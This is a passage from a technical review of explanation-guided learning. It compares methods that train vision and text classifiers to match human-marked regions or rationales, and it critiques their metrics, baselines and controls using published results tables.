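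This pattern makes sense. If a network answers "blue" because it used the wrong object, a faithful explanation highlights that object and doesn't match the human marks. An unfaithful explanation may highlight the right object anyway. The paper takes the pattern as a sign that EGL improves accuracy by making faithful explanations more plausible, but notes that the trends aren't necessarily causal. Easy questions alone could produce some of the curve, because a question about one large object in an uncluttered scene is easier to answer and its explanation is easier to match to the human marks. A stronger test would check whether the explanations for the answers that VISFIS corrected were faithful and had moved towards the marked objects.

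In *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) used medical images to test the assumption that networks which generalise well have heat maps in the right place. They built two diagnostic tasks in which the disease was correlated with the hospital site or the camera view, and changed that correlation at test. They then trained networks with several methods that use expert masks, including the loss of Ross and colleagues and a new loss that encourages the same internal activations whether or not the background is scrambled. These methods changed the heat maps and improved accuracy under the shift, but the networks with better maps did not consistently generalise better.

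They did find a strong relationship on artificial images, where the task was to tell one cross from two. In training, a small box in a bottom corner indicated the answer. When the box switched corners at test, the ordinary network's AUC dropped to about zero, so it ranked nearly every pair of images the wrong way round. Methods that moved the maps off the box fixed this. In real scans, a difference between hospitals may affect the contrast or noise of the whole image, and a mask can't separate that from the disease. The same limit applied to the colour cast in the experiments by Dembinsky and colleagues.

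Viviano and colleagues also trained a control network on images with scrambled backgrounds, without an explanation loss. It generalised well on the artificial images, yet its average map still highlighted the box. The network had never learned what the box meant, so the map was probably misleading, and a reviewer who trusted it would have rejected a good model.

### Right-reason metrics and shifted accuracy

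VISFIS improved all three RRR metrics, which check the model's answer after hiding either the marked or the unmarked regions. On CLEVR-XAI, however, random subsets alone raised RRR-Sufficiency by 25 points, 88% of the gain from the sufficiency term with human marks. They produced only a third of VISFIS's 7-point gain in shifted accuracy.

Ying and colleagues then tested whether the metrics help predict which models will stay accurate under a shift. They fitted statistical models on 90 trained networks at a time to predict accuracy under the shift from in-distribution measurements, then tested the predictions on 10 other networks.

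| Predictors | Correlation with shifted accuracy on CLEVR-XAI |
|---|---|
| RRR-Sufficiency | 0.333 |
| RRR-Invariance | 0.157 |
| RRR-Uncertainty | 0.021 |
| In-distribution accuracy | 0.863 |
| In-distribution accuracy and all RRR metrics | 0.852 |
| In-distribution accuracy and average confidence | 0.907 |

Adding the RRR metrics made the predictions slightly worse. Even on the 90 networks used for fitting, the metrics raised the correlation only from 0.870 to 0.874, so overfitting isn't the main reason. Results were similar for VQA-HAT and for LXMERT. On GQA, the metrics raised the correlation from 0.859 to 0.875, but average confidence did equally well, at 0.876.

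One interpretation is that the metrics don't measure reasoning. We want a model to be right for the right reasons because it should then be right more often when the data change. If a model's score can rise by 25 points because it was trained on inputs with missing regions, the score mostly reflects how well the model handles such inputs. Ying and colleagues lean towards this interpretation and say they can't recommend the metrics as measures of generalisation, though they still consider the properties desirable in themselves.

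The alternative is that shifted accuracy is the wrong standard. Reich and Schultz (2024), in *On the Role of Visual Grounding in VQA*, argue that a good shifted test should be impossible to pass without visual grounding, which means basing the answer on the relevant parts of the image. They write the requirement as

$$\text{correct answer}\;\rightarrow\;\text{correct reasoning}\;\wedge\;\text{visual grounding}$$

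On such a test, correct answers with bad grounding would hardly occur. Better grounding still wouldn't guarantee better accuracy, because the reasoning could fail.

They check this with a metric from *Measuring Faithful and Plausible Visual Grounding in VQA* (2023), which hides objects much as the RRR metrics do. Grounding is good if the model keeps its answer when it sees only the relevant objects and changes it when it sees only the irrelevant ones. Crossing this with correctness gives four groups, like the reasonability matrix but based on the model's behaviour instead of its heat map. Here are the results for UpDn on GQA-CP-large, a split that Ying and colleagues made for their study, in percent of all questions:

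| | In-distribution | Shifted |
|---|---|---|
| Good grounding, correct answer | 18.7 | 14.9 |
| Good grounding, wrong answer | 5.7 | 8.5 |
| Bad grounding, correct answer | 45.9 | 29.7 |
| Bad grounding, wrong answer | 29.8 | 46.9 |

Two thirds of the correct answers on the shifted test had bad grounding. If models can get so many answers right without using the relevant objects, accuracy on this test is a poor measure of whether they used them, and a valid metric of reasoning needn't predict accuracy here.

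The two-thirds figure is probably too high. The grounding metric counts an answer as badly grounded if it stays the same when only irrelevant objects are visible, but a well-grounded model that has to guess on a yes-or-no question will repeat its answer about half the time. The argument is also partly circular, because it uses one test based on hidden objects to defend others of the same kind. If hiding objects mostly measures how models react to strange inputs, the grounding figures are unreliable too.

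Still, the same table gives some independent support for the grounding metric. Accuracy fell from 77% in-distribution to 64% on shifted data among well-grounded answers, and from 61% to 39% among badly grounded ones. For LXMERT, the drops were 11 points and 18 points respectively. So the metric picks out answers that hold up better under a shift, and it can do this for single questions even if averages over whole models predict very little.

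A simpler argument also supports the second interpretation, and it doesn't depend on hiding anything. The shifted sets in the VISFIS study change how often each answer goes with each kind of question, so they mainly test whether a model guesses from the question's wording. The RRR metrics concern which parts of the image a model uses. A model could use the right object and still favour "red" because it was the usual answer in training. It would then have good RRR scores and poor accuracy on the shifted sets, and both measurements would be correct.

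For RRR-Sufficiency, the first interpretation is better supported, because much of its improvement came without any information about which regions matter. For the other two metrics, the question is still open, because the study's shift didn't test what they measure. A better experiment would plant a cue in the unmarked regions, such as an extra object whose colour matches the answer in training, and break that link at test time. If RRR-Invariance and RRR-Uncertainty still failed to predict which models lose accuracy, they would be hard to defend as measures of reasoning.

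### Controls for a sound comparison

Beating a model without EGL isn't enough to credit the annotations. *From Attribution to Action*, for example, finds that two versions of its method with externally produced masks outperform a version without guidance, and takes this as confirmation of the value of explanation supervision. Random scores passed the same test on VQA-CPv2. A study that wants to attribute a gain to the content of human explanations should train several versions of the model:

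| Version | What it controls for |
|---|---|
| Label loss only, with equally long fine-tuning on the same images | Additional training |
| Explanation loss with random masks, redrawn every epoch | Regularisation from the loss itself |
| Explanation loss with masks swapped between images | The typical size, shape and position of the masks |
| Human masks used to hide the background, with no explanation loss | The masks as extra information about the input |
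| A regulariser that needs no masks | Whether annotation is worth its cost |

Swapped masks are a stricter control than random ones. Photographers tend to put the subject in the middle, so a mask from another photograph still carries the information that the edges rarely matter. *Regularization Through Reasoning* (2025) reports a similar gradation in language models fine-tuned to rate conversations, where random words replaced the written explanations in the training data. Words from a dictionary did no better than no explanation on several datasets. Words drawn from the pool of real explanations did help, and words from explanations with the same rating helped more, presumably because they hint at the rating. The original explanations helped most. The choice of random words therefore affects whether the control suggests that the content of the explanations accounts for all of the gain or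 only part of it.

Each version also needs its own tuning, because a penalty weight chosen for the human masks can put the version with random masks at a disadvantage. *NeSySpec* (2026), which compares several explanation losses with a new method for auditing aircraft specifications, notes that its first runs gave the competing losses the same weight of 1 and let the penalties for different images in a batch affect each other. A ranking from such runs is weak evidence about the methods. On one of the paper's test sets, a model that always gives the same answer is 92.6% accurate, so researchers should also report the accuracy of constant guessing.

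A study should report the difference in accuracy between the version with human masks and the best version without them, with a confidence interval, on both in-distribution and shifted data. Saying only that the two "did not differ significantly" is much less informative, because a small study can miss a real difference. The comparison should cover several random splits as well as several seeds, since the gain from VISFIS varied nearly threefold between splits of one dataset. For explanations, the study should report the difference in plausibility on images that both versions answer correctly, computed for the true class with an explainer that neither version used in training.

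## Comparing methods on vision benchmarks

Published comparisons of EGL methods on images rarely include these controls, so a ranking may depend on the network, the explainer or the metric as much as on the method. The broadest comparison is in the survey by Gao and colleagues, who tested six methods and two ordinary networks on four small tasks.

### Six methods with 100 training images

In four binary classification tasks, the networks had to tell men from women in photographs, natural scenes from urban ones, faces with glasses from faces without, and X-rays of baggage with a prohibited item from those without. Each task had only 100 training images. The test sets had 700 images for the first two tasks, 392 for glasses and 5,298 for baggage. Annotators drew the masks for the first two tasks by hand. For the glasses task, the masks are outlines of the eyes and glasses, and for baggage they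 are bounding boxes.

Four of the methods learn from masks:

- GRADIA minimises the average absolute difference between the Grad-CAM map and the human mask.
- RES also guides Grad-CAM, with a loss that tolerates imprecise masks.
- RRR is a later variant of the gradient penalty of Ross and colleagues.
- CDEP penalises the contribution of irrelevant regions, as estimated by contextual decomposition.

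The other two methods need no masks. Saliency-guided training (SGT) trains the network to keep its prediction when the lowest-scoring pixels are hidden. SENN, a "self-explaining" network, has its own architecture that represents the image as a few learned concepts, each with a relevance score. Its extra losses keep these scores stable for similar inputs.

The researchers computed Grad-CAM maps for every network and kept the pixels that scored above 0.5. The scores come from three runs and are shown here in percent:

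| Method | Network | Gender accuracy | Gender IoU | Scene accuracy | Scene IoU | Glasses accuracy | Glasses IoU | Baggage accuracy | Baggage IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No EGL | ResNet50 | 68.0 | 14.7 | 94.7 | 39.7 | 99.1 | 13.4 | 96.1 | 19.5 |
| GRADIA | ResNet50 | 69.5 | 24.3 | 95.2 | 37.8 | 99.0 | 37.5 | 97.4 | 21.3 |
| RES | ResNet50 | 69.0 | 24.0 | 95.6 | 43.5 | 99.1 | 30.2 | 96.2 | 23.5 |
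| SGT | ResNet50 | 64.5 | 4.4 | 93.7 | 5.6 | 99.6 | 29.2 | 96.2 | 6.2 |
| No EGL | VGG16 | 63.7 | 5.8 | 95.3 | 19.1 | 99.6 | 29.9 | 91.7 | 14.7 |
| RRR | VGG16 | 62.4 | 9.1 | 95.3 | 22.4 | 99.4 | 33.2 | 95.0 | 15.5 |
| CDEP | VGG16 | 62.8 | 10.0 | 93.4 | 12.7 | 99.6 | 4.2 | 95.9 | 6.1 |
| SENN | Its own | 58.9 | 6.2 | 73.3 | 8.2 | 79.7 | 4.5 | 75.4 | 4.2 |

Gao and colleagues conclude that GRADIA has the best accuracy and faithfulness overall and RES the best agreement with the masks. Both use ResNet50, while RRR and CDEP use the older VGG16, and the choice of network strongly affects IoU. Without EGL, ResNet50 has about twice the IoU of VGG16 on scenes but less than half on glasses. It is fairer to compare each method with the same network trained without EGL. By that comparison, RES and RRR raise IoU on all four tasks, GRADIA on three, and CDEP and SGT on one each. SENN has no matching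 baseline, so its low scores may come from its small network rather than its explanation losses.

GRADIA and RES also benefit from the choice of explainer. They are the only methods that directly guide Grad-CAM maps, which are what the evaluation scores. CDEP could have improved the explanations from contextual decomposition on every task, and this table would not show it.

Most of the differences in accuracy are too small to interpret. GRADIA's gain of 1.5 points on gender is about 10 of 700 test images, and an accuracy near 69% on that many images has a standard error of 1.7 points. On glasses, every network except SENN scored between 99.0% and 99.6%, a range of about two images. The baggage test set is large enough to separate the methods. CDEP gained the most there over its matching baseline (4.2 points), but its IoU fell by more than half. RRR had the next largest gain (3.3 points),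 while GRADIA gained 1.3. Each task used only one set of 100 training images, and the survey doesn't report the spread between runs, so another draw might change the order.

### Scores that contradict each other

On the glasses task, the ordinary ResNet50 has an IoU of 0.134 and an F1 of 0.971. If both scores compared the same two binary masks, as the survey says, a mean IoU of 0.134 would allow a mean F1 of at most 0.236. F1 exceeds the limit set by IoU in 31 of the table's 32 rows, so the survey's description can't be right. The same group produced the survey and *RES*, so the survey probably uses the F1 from *RES*, which also gives credit for avoiding unimportant regions. Almost all of a portrait is neither eyes nor glasses, so that credit would be easy to get on this task.

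The choice of score affects the conclusions. On glasses, GRADIA nearly triples IoU, from 0.134 to 0.375, while F1, computed from the same heat maps, falls slightly, from 0.971 to 0.949. IoU is the safer score here because its definition is clear.

The faithfulness scores are just as hard to interpret. On gender, SGT has the best sufficiency of any method (0.002) and the worst IoU (0.044). Its comprehensiveness is also low (0.012), so removing either the highlighted region or everything else hardly changes the predicted probability. Training on masked inputs would produce this result even with a random heat map. CDEP's two scores on glasses are similarly low (0.003 and 0.004). That network is 99.6% accurate, so it must be using something in the image, but neither score helps locate it.

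Gao and colleagues trace some of the differences to map size. On baggage, the ordinary VGG16 has a sufficiency of −0.010, better than the other networks, and its maps are on average 84% larger than those of RES and 33% larger than those of GRADIA. A larger map keeps more of the image, so size could well explain the good sufficiency. They also attribute the network's poor comprehensiveness of −0.026 to size, but deleting a larger region should normally remove more evidence and lower confidence further. Here confidence rose slightly, so the map probably missed what the network was using.

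The heat maps for SGT on baggage raise the same doubt. They highlight the white area outside the bag, and the survey attributes the method's low accuracy to this, but its accuracy was 96.2%, level with RES and above the ordinary ResNet50. Either the maps misrepresent what the network uses, or the network uses some cue in the empty area that predicts prohibited items. Covering the item in each test image would help show which, because a network that uses the item should then change its answer.

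The survey's metrics therefore measure plausibility and, weakly, faithfulness. All of its accuracy figures come from test images drawn from the same distribution as the training images, so they can't show that a model generalises better under distribution shift or that it has changed which features it relies on. The comparison also lacks a random-mask control and a random-highlighting baseline for the faithfulness scores.

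### Four losses on larger photo collections

Rao, Böhle and colleagues (2023), in *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations*, varied the parts of EGL separately. They used PASCAL VOC and MS COCO, two collections of everyday photographs in which one image can contain several kinds of object, and took bounding boxes as the human explanations. For a heat map scaled so that its highest value is 1, they compared four losses:

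- L1 is the mean absolute difference between map and box, as in GRADIA.
- PPCE, a per-pixel cross-entropy, penalises low scores inside the box and ignores everything outside.
- RRR* adds up the squared scores outside the box and ignores everything inside.
- The Energy loss, which they introduced, is the energy-based pointing game (EPG) with a minus sign, so minimising it raises the share of the total score that falls in the box.

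A box usually contains some background, and the losses differ in how they treat it. Suppose an image has four pixels. The first two show the object, the third is background inside the box, and the fourth is outside the box.

| Heat map | L1 | PPCE | RRR* | EPG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object only: 1, 1, 0.1, 0 | 0.23 | 0.77 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Whole box: 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Object and outside: 1, 1, 0.1, 1 | 0.48 | 0.77 | 1 | 0.68 |

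L1 and PPCE favour the second map, which fills the box, even though the first is arguably better. PPCE also gives the first and third maps the same loss, so it doesn't discourage a cue in the background. Energy and RRR* penalise only the third map.

The researchers combined these losses with several explainers, including input × gradient, integrated gradients and Grad-CAM. They also used B-cos networks, which are designed so that the output is an exact sum of contributions from the pixels, and those contributions serve as the explanation. They trained each combination with three penalty weights, measuring classification with F1 and localisation with EPG and IoU. Since a higher localisation score often comes with a lower classification score, they kept every version that no other version beat on all three metrics on the validation images, and compared these sets on the test images.

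The Energy loss gave the best trade-off between F1 and EPG in every configuration, and L1 gave the best trade-off between F1 and IoU with few exceptions, so each loss did best on the metric it most resembles. A more informative check used exact object outlines, which are available for some VOC test images and were never used in training. Within the boxes, the Energy loss put more of the score on the object itself than L1 did. This check still measures the guided explainer, so it supports greater plausibility but doesn't show what the network relies on.

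At the input layer, B-cos networks did best. One trained with the Energy loss reached an EPG of 71.7% at an F1 of 79.4%, while the best EPG for an ordinary ResNet-50 was 55.8%, at an F1 of 69.0%. B-cos networks also started with better-localised explanations, so part of the gap existed before any guidance.

Guiding a deeper layer saves computation, because the optimiser doesn't have to trace the explanation back through the whole network. When Rao and colleagues guided a middle layer of a B-cos network, explanations at the input improved almost as much as with direct guidance, and training was 1.7 times as fast. In Ferreira and colleagues' sentiment classifier, by contrast, guiding top-layer attention left the other layers' explanations unchanged. A likely reason for the difference is that each position in a convolutional network's deeper layers still corresponds roughly to one area of the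 image.

### What localisation costs

Classification sometimes improved along with localisation. With integrated gradients, for example, one version gained 7.2 points of EPG and 1.4 points of F1 on VOC. More often, F1 fell as localisation rose. Rao and colleagues point out that misleading context in the training images is equally present in the test images, so ignoring it doesn't improve test scores, and the guided network also loses useful context.

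Sauter, Miletić and colleagues (2024) reproduced part of this work in a study of the same name. They trained 18 of the 480 guided configurations, once each, on COCO. The Energy loss again scored highest on EPG. They couldn't test the result for IoU because the original thresholds were unavailable. Gains in both F1 and localisation appeared mostly in B-cos networks, whereas the original study had found them in the other two kinds. It is therefore hard to predict which networks will classify better as well as localise better.

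They also found that EPG depends heavily on box size (a correlation of 0.82). On 100 COCO images, a guided B-cos network had a mean EPG of 0.35, but only 0.16 of the total score fell within the object's exact outline. More than half of the score counted as correct under EPG therefore fell on background inside the box.

To test whether that background is useful, Sauter and colleagues showed people six cropped objects and then the full images. Of the 99 answers people changed, 80% went from wrong to right. The images were chosen because the objects were hard to recognise alone, so the result doesn't measure how often context matters, but it does show that a mask can exclude evidence people use. In another test, boxes on 8% of the VOC training images gave better results than exact outlines on 8%, possibly because boxes include some of this background.

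Explanation guidance can work with few annotated images. With boxes on 1% of the VOC training images, or 25 images, Rao and colleagues raised EPG by up to 23 points and lost 0.3 points of F1. The IoU gain with the same number of boxes was only 1.4 points, and it came with a loss of 2.5 points of F1. Boxes on 10% of the images worked about as well as boxes on all of them. Enlarging the training boxes by up to 50% barely affected the Energy loss but clearly harmed L1, as the four-pixel example would suggest, because L1 pushes the map to fill the whole box. Sauter and colleagues confirmed this on COCO.

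### The same birds with opposite masks

The best evidence on reliance in these two studies comes from the 100% version of Waterbirds, in which bird and background always match during training. Rao and colleagues used boxes on 1% of the images to train B-cos networks either to name the bird, with a mask covering the bird, or to name the background, with a mask covering everything except the bird.

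During training, these are the same task. The labels "landbird" and "land" apply to exactly the same images, so only the masks differ. The tasks come apart on test images of waterbirds on land, where a network that uses the bird gives one answer and a network that uses the background gives the other. The table converts the published accuracies into the percentage of these images on which the network's answer followed the bird:

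| | No guidance | Mask on the bird | Mask on the background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original study, Energy loss | 43.4 | 56.1 | 37.2 |
| Original study, L1 loss | 43.4 | 51.1 | 41.2 |
| Reproduction, Energy loss | 40.5 | 55.0 | 36.9 |
| Reproduction, L1 loss | 40.5 | 52.1 | 42.8 |

With the Energy loss, swapping the masks changed the figure by 19 points in the original and 18 in the reproduction. Regularisation that ignores the content of the masks can't easily explain this, because it would have to push the answers in opposite directions. Neither team presents the experiment as a control for mask content, but it works as one, and it measures the networks' answers without a heat map, so it is good evidence that guidance changed what the networks relied on. The evidence is weaker for L1, because the background masks in the reproduction moved the answers slightly towards the bird.

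The effect is also incomplete, since the network misclassified 44% of waterbirds on land even with masks on the bird. Yang's method did far better on this version of the dataset, but it used masks for far more images and was tuned on the missing combinations, so the two results are weak evidence of which loss is better.

### Masks that no person drew

*From Attribution to Action* avoids annotation altogether. Its method, ALIGN, trains a second, small network called a masker alongside the classifier. The masker gives every pixel of an image *x* a value between 0 and 1, which together form a mask *M*, and its main loss is

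$$L_{\text{dist}}=\Big(\big[f_y(x\odot M)-f_y(x\odot(1-M))\big]-1\Big)^2$$

where *f*<sub>y</sub> is the classifier's probability for the correct class and ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. If the classifier is 90% confident on the part inside the mask and 20% confident on the rest, the difference is 0.7 and the loss is 0.09. A mask over the whole image would also do well, so two further terms favour small and smooth masks. The training alternates between updating the masker and updating the classifier, whose Grad-CAM map has to match the current mask.

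Nothing in this procedure indicates which evidence is legitimate. If the classifier recognises coyotes by the bushes in front of one camera, the masker can lower its loss by marking the bushes, and the classifier then learns to highlight them. The paper's theory doesn't address this problem, because it compares a model that may use the background with one that is assumed not to.

The paper tests ALIGN on two collections. VLCS has about 25,000 photographs of five kinds of object from four older datasets, and Terra Incognita has about 11,000 camera-trap images of animals from four locations. *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses the same collections to test a method called EGAT. Several people worked on both papers. EGAT adds adversarial training, in which the network learns from images with tiny changes chosen to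 mislead it. It also keeps the network's prediction and heat map stable under those changes. The target for the heat map is the greyscale version of the image.

The ALIGN paper had tried greyscale targets as an alternative to the learned masks. Here are accuracies, in percent, on test images from the same source as the training images:

| Subset | ResNet-18, no EGL | ResNet-18, greyscale target | ResNet-18, ALIGN | ResNet-50, no EGL | ResNet-50, EGAT |
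|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC2007 | 85.4 | 86.9 | 86.9 | 84.9 | 86.7 |
| LabelMe | 80.8 | 78.8 | 80.2 | 76.2 | 78.7 |
| Caltech101 | 99.7 | 99.9 | 100.0 | 98.7 | 99.7 |
| SUN09 | 80.9 | 80.1 | 82.5 | 81.3 | 83.6 |
| Location 38 | 77.9 | 78.0 | 83.6 | 86.0 | 85.2 |
| Location 43 | 76.4 | 70.1 | 72.5 | 80.4 | 81.7 |
| Location 46 | 72.7 | 75.9 | 77.3 | 79.1 | 78.7 |
| Location 100 | 88.5 | 89.5 | 90.5 | 92.3 | 91.2 |

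ALIGN beat its baseline on six of the eight subsets, and by an average of 1.4 points across all eight. Greyscale targets are a useful control because brightness contains little information about which region matters. ALIGN did better than this control on every subset, by 1.8 points on average, though by only 0.01 points on VOC2007. The learned masks therefore probably contribute something, but it is hard to be more definite because the tables do not report the spread between runs.

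The paper's version "without" explanation guidance can't serve as a baseline without EGL, because its 32 scores are identical to those of DRE, an earlier EGL method that keeps heat maps consistent across different data. Fixed masks also didn't clearly improve on this version, despite the claim in the text. Accuracy was lower on six of eight subsets with masks from a general segmentation model and on four of eight with greyscale. The row for a method called IRM has identical figures for SUN09 and VOC2007, so at least one of them must be a copying error.

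ALIGN's test on shifted data is closer to what EGL is meant to achieve. The researchers trained on one VLCS dataset and tested on the other three, which gives 12 pairs. ALIGN had the highest accuracy in eight pairs and did worse than training without EGL in the other four. Its accuracy averaged 65.9%, against 64.6% without EGL, and the change in single pairs ranged from a loss of 7.6 points to a gain of 6.6. SGT averaged 63.4%, and SGDrop, which hides the most important pixels during training so that the network learns to use others, averaged 60.5%. These results are modest evidence that ALIGN generalises better, but they don't show that the gain came from relying on the objects.

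EGAT's large gains are in robustness to attack. On LabelMe, it classified 55.7% of adversarially altered images correctly, compared with 7.3% for the best competing method. On Location 46, the figures were 42.4% and 3.8%. The main comparison doesn't include ordinary adversarial training against the same attack, which could account for most of these gains. According to the paper, removing any of the loss terms harms either robustness or the quality of the explanations, so it is unclear whether the greyscale target helps robustness at all.

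Chen and colleagues also offer a theoretical argument. For two images *x* and *x′* that show the same object on different backgrounds, the change in the output has an upper limit:

$$\|f(x')-f(x)\|\le\|\nabla_{\text{bg}}f(x)\|\,\|\Delta\|+\frac{\kappa}{2}\|\Delta\|^2$$

Δ is the difference between the backgrounds, ∇<sub>bg</sub>*f* is the gradient with respect to the background pixels, and κ limits how fast the gradient can change. A network with small background gradients will change little, but the argument also needs EGAT to make those gradients small, and it isn't clear why it should. According to the paper's discussion of earlier methods, a heat map can be stable and still point to a misleading region. Matching a greyscale image rewards bright pixels, whether they belong to a white dog or to the sky.

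Both papers measured comprehensiveness and sufficiency. ALIGN improved both on seven of eight subsets. EGAT improved comprehensiveness on seven but worsened sufficiency on seven. On Location 100, removing the highlighted region lowered EGAT's confidence by 86 points, and keeping only that region lowered it by 51. A network merely sensitive to missing pixels would also show this pattern, so the scores in both papers need a random-highlighting baseline.

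### Expert marks on chest X-rays

Medical images are a natural use for human masks, since experts can say where a disease is visible. Shu, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Explanation-Guided Learning for Transformer-Based Chest X-Ray Diagnosis*, trained a Vision Transformer to detect four conditions, using 3,025 images for training and validation and 553 for testing. The network produces one attention map per condition. One loss compares each map with the radiologists' marks, using a version of the Dice coefficient that adds a penalty for highlighted pixels outside them. The other needs no marks and pushes the maps for different conditions apart:

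$$L_{\text{DAL}}=\frac{2}{C(C-1)}\sum_{i<j}\big|S(A_i,A_j)\big|$$

*A*<sub>i</sub> is the attention map for condition *i*, *C* is the number of conditions and *S* is cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical maps and 0 for maps that don't overlap. With four conditions, the loss averages over six pairs. The table gives means and standard deviations over five runs, in percent:

| Training | AUC | F1 |
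|---|---|---|
| No explanation loss | 88.1 ± 0.3 | 68.2 ± 2.5 |
| Radiologists' marks only | 88.4 ± 0.2 | 66.9 ± 1.2 |
| Separate maps only | 89.3 ± 1.0 | 67.6 ± 1.2 |
| Both | 89.3 ± 0.7 | 69.4 ± 1.9 |

The hybrid leads on F1 but not on AUC, although Shu and colleagues describe it as better than either part alone. Adding the radiologists' marks to the loss that doesn't use them left AUC unchanged, and the hybrid's 1.8-point lead in F1 is only about twice the uncertainty that five runs leave in such a difference. The evidence for using the marks is therefore weak here, while the other loss probably raised AUC by about a point.

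The paper also claims better agreement with the experts, but it supports this with example images rather than an overlap score. It measures generalisation by the gap between validation and test scores. The hybrid has a smaller gap, 1.5 points of AUC instead of 2.5, but the validation and test images come from the same collection. Images from another hospital would be a better test, as would a version trained with the marks shuffled between patients.

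### Which rankings carry over

Losses that use masks directly usually make a model's explanations match the masks more closely, when measured with the explainer the loss guides. RES did so on four tasks in the survey, and the Energy loss did so on both photo collections and in the reproduction. Methods without masks did not do so consistently. No method consistently achieves the highest accuracy on ordinary test images across studies.

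Even the ranking of two closely related methods can change from one paper to another. In the original RES paper, RES beat GRADIA by 1.3 points on the gender task. In the survey, which used the same dataset and also 100 training images, GRADIA was ahead by half a point. Differences this small are a poor basis for choosing a method.

The choice of network often matters more than the EGL method. With ResNet-18, SGDrop did better than ordinary training at three of the four Terra Incognita locations. With ResNet-50, in the EGAT paper, it did worse at all four, by 8 points at Location 38. An ordinary ResNet-50 was also more accurate than ALIGN on ResNet-18 at every location. The two papers may have split the images differently, so the larger network may not account for the whole difference. Still, a table that mixed their results would rank the methods mainly by network.

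These studies don't separate the possible effects of the number of labels and the number of masks. In the survey, the networks had 100 labels and 100 masks, so the masks may have helped simply by showing a poorly trained network where the object was. Rao and colleagues had labels for every image and still needed only 25 boxes to shift the explanations. Varying the two numbers independently on one network would show whether masks mainly substitute for missing labels.

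Masks make the clearest difference to answers when the right and wrong evidence predict the labels equally well in training but not in testing. This happened with the opposite masks on Waterbirds and with most methods on the planted squares that Friedrich and colleagues used. Such tests are also better than IoU on ordinary photographs for comparing methods, because a method can't do well on them by improving only its heat maps.

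## Comparing methods that learn from highlighted words

Researchers who work on text usually call the human explanation a rationale. It consists of highlighted words or sentences, and much of the data comes from *ERASER*, the collection that introduced the usual definitions of comprehensiveness and sufficiency. Four of its datasets matter here:

| Dataset | Task | What annotators highlighted | Average text / rationale, in tokens |
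|---|---|---|---|
| Movie Reviews | Is the review positive or negative? | Phrases | Full-length reviews |
| MultiRC | Is this answer to a question about the text correct? | Sentences | 336 / 52 |
| FEVER | Does the Wikipedia text support or refute the claim? | Sentences | 356 / 47 |
| e-SNLI | Does one sentence follow from another, contradict it, or neither? | Words | 24 / 6 |

One MultiRC text is about a girl planning a birthday party, and the model has to judge whether she called five people. The answer follows from two sentences, which say that she called all of her friends and that she has five friends. MultiRC rationales consist of whole sentences, so all ten words in these two would count as important. A model that relied only on "all" and "five" would have a good reason for its answer but an IoU of 0.2. In an e-SNLI example, one sentence describes a big dog catching a ball on its nose,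 and the other adds that the dog is sitting down. With word-level marking, an annotator could highlight just "sitting down", which the first sentence doesn't mention.

Plausibility scores from different datasets are hard to compare. A method that selects whole sentences has an advantage on MultiRC and FEVER. Even highlighting the entire text gives an IoU of about 0.15 on MultiRC and 0.26 on e-SNLI.

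### Choosing the words before answering

The survey by Gao and colleagues compares five methods on Movie Reviews, MultiRC and FEVER. Most of them use an extractor to select words and a predictor to answer from those words alone, rather than guiding an explainer. This makes the highlights faithful in one respect, because the predictor can't use words it never receives. But the extractor reads the whole text, so it could still encode the answer in its choice of words.

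The *ERASER* method trains the extractor first, then the predictor. FRESH also keeps the two separate, while Expred learns to highlight and answer jointly. Glockner, Habernal and Gurevych select whole sentences, using a method they presented as needing no human rationales. In *What to Learn, and How*, Carton, Kanoria and Tan (2021) give the predictor the full text and tag each word to show whether the extractor selected it.

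The survey's scores are below, with the accuracy of the same network trained without rationales in brackets. Expred has no matching baseline.

| Dataset | Method | Accuracy (%) | IoU | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movie Reviews | *ERASER* method | 82.6 (62.2) | 0.598 | 0.128 | 0.093 |
| | Glockner | 56.4 (51.6) | 0.541 | 0.114 | 0.103 |
| | Carton | 83.4 (75.6) | 0.585 | 0.138 | 0.084 |
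| | Expred | 79.4 | 0.639 | 0.094 | 0.076 |
| | FRESH | 67.8 (62.2) | 0.569 | 0.144 | 0.093 |
| MultiRC | *ERASER* method | 63.9 (59.3) | 0.448 | 0.039 | 0.132 |
| | Glockner | 58.7 (56.4) | 0.409 | 0.065 | 0.136 |
| | Carton | 64.7 (62.7) | 0.473 | 0.074 | 0.076 |
| | Expred | 63.8 | 0.447 | 0.032 | 0.061 |
| | FRESH | 60.7 (59.3) | 0.437 | 0.096 | 0.113 |
| FEVER | *ERASER* method | 87.4 (85.1) | 0.679 | 0.036 | 0.053 |
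| | Glockner | 83.5 (82.2) | 0.672 | 0.122 | 0.066 |
| | Carton | 89.3 (87.2) | 0.707 | 0.084 | 0.048 |
| | Expred | 90.3 | 0.696 | 0.043 | 0.027 |
| | FRESH | 86.2 (85.1) | 0.627 | 0.106 | 0.053 |

All four methods with a matching baseline beat that baseline on every dataset, but the baselines are weak. Carton and colleagues report 68.1% on MultiRC for an ordinary BERT, which is higher than the score of any method in the survey. *ER-Test* reports 89.8% on full-length film reviews for a model trained without rationales on single sentences from film reviews, which is also higher than any surveyed method's score. That model accepts much longer texts than BERT does, so part of the surveyed methods' gain on film reviews may come from directing a network to the right part of a text that is too long for it. The film test set has only 200 reviews, so the 0.8-point lead of Carton's method over *ERASER*'s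 amounts to about two reviews.

The methods rank differently on plausibility and faithfulness. On Movie Reviews, Expred has the highest IoU and the lowest comprehensiveness. Across the five methods, the rank correlation between IoU and comprehensiveness is −0.4 on Movie Reviews, −0.1 on MultiRC and −0.5 on FEVER. The rank correlation between IoU and sufficiency, with low sufficiency scores ranked as better, is 0.8, 0.5 and 0.7 on the same datasets. Five methods are too few for a reliable estimate, but these results don't suggest that more human-like highlights are more comprehensive. Chrysostomou and Aletras cite earlier work that also found no correlation between plausibility and faithfulness.

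The two faithfulness measures also give conflicting results. Expred has the best sufficiency on all three datasets but the worst or second-worst comprehensiveness. Redundant text could produce this pattern. If a reviewer praises the acting in one paragraph and the script in the next, either paragraph is enough to classify the review, and removing one leaves the other. Training on selected words also tends to improve sufficiency by itself, and the survey has no random-highlighting baseline to correct for this.

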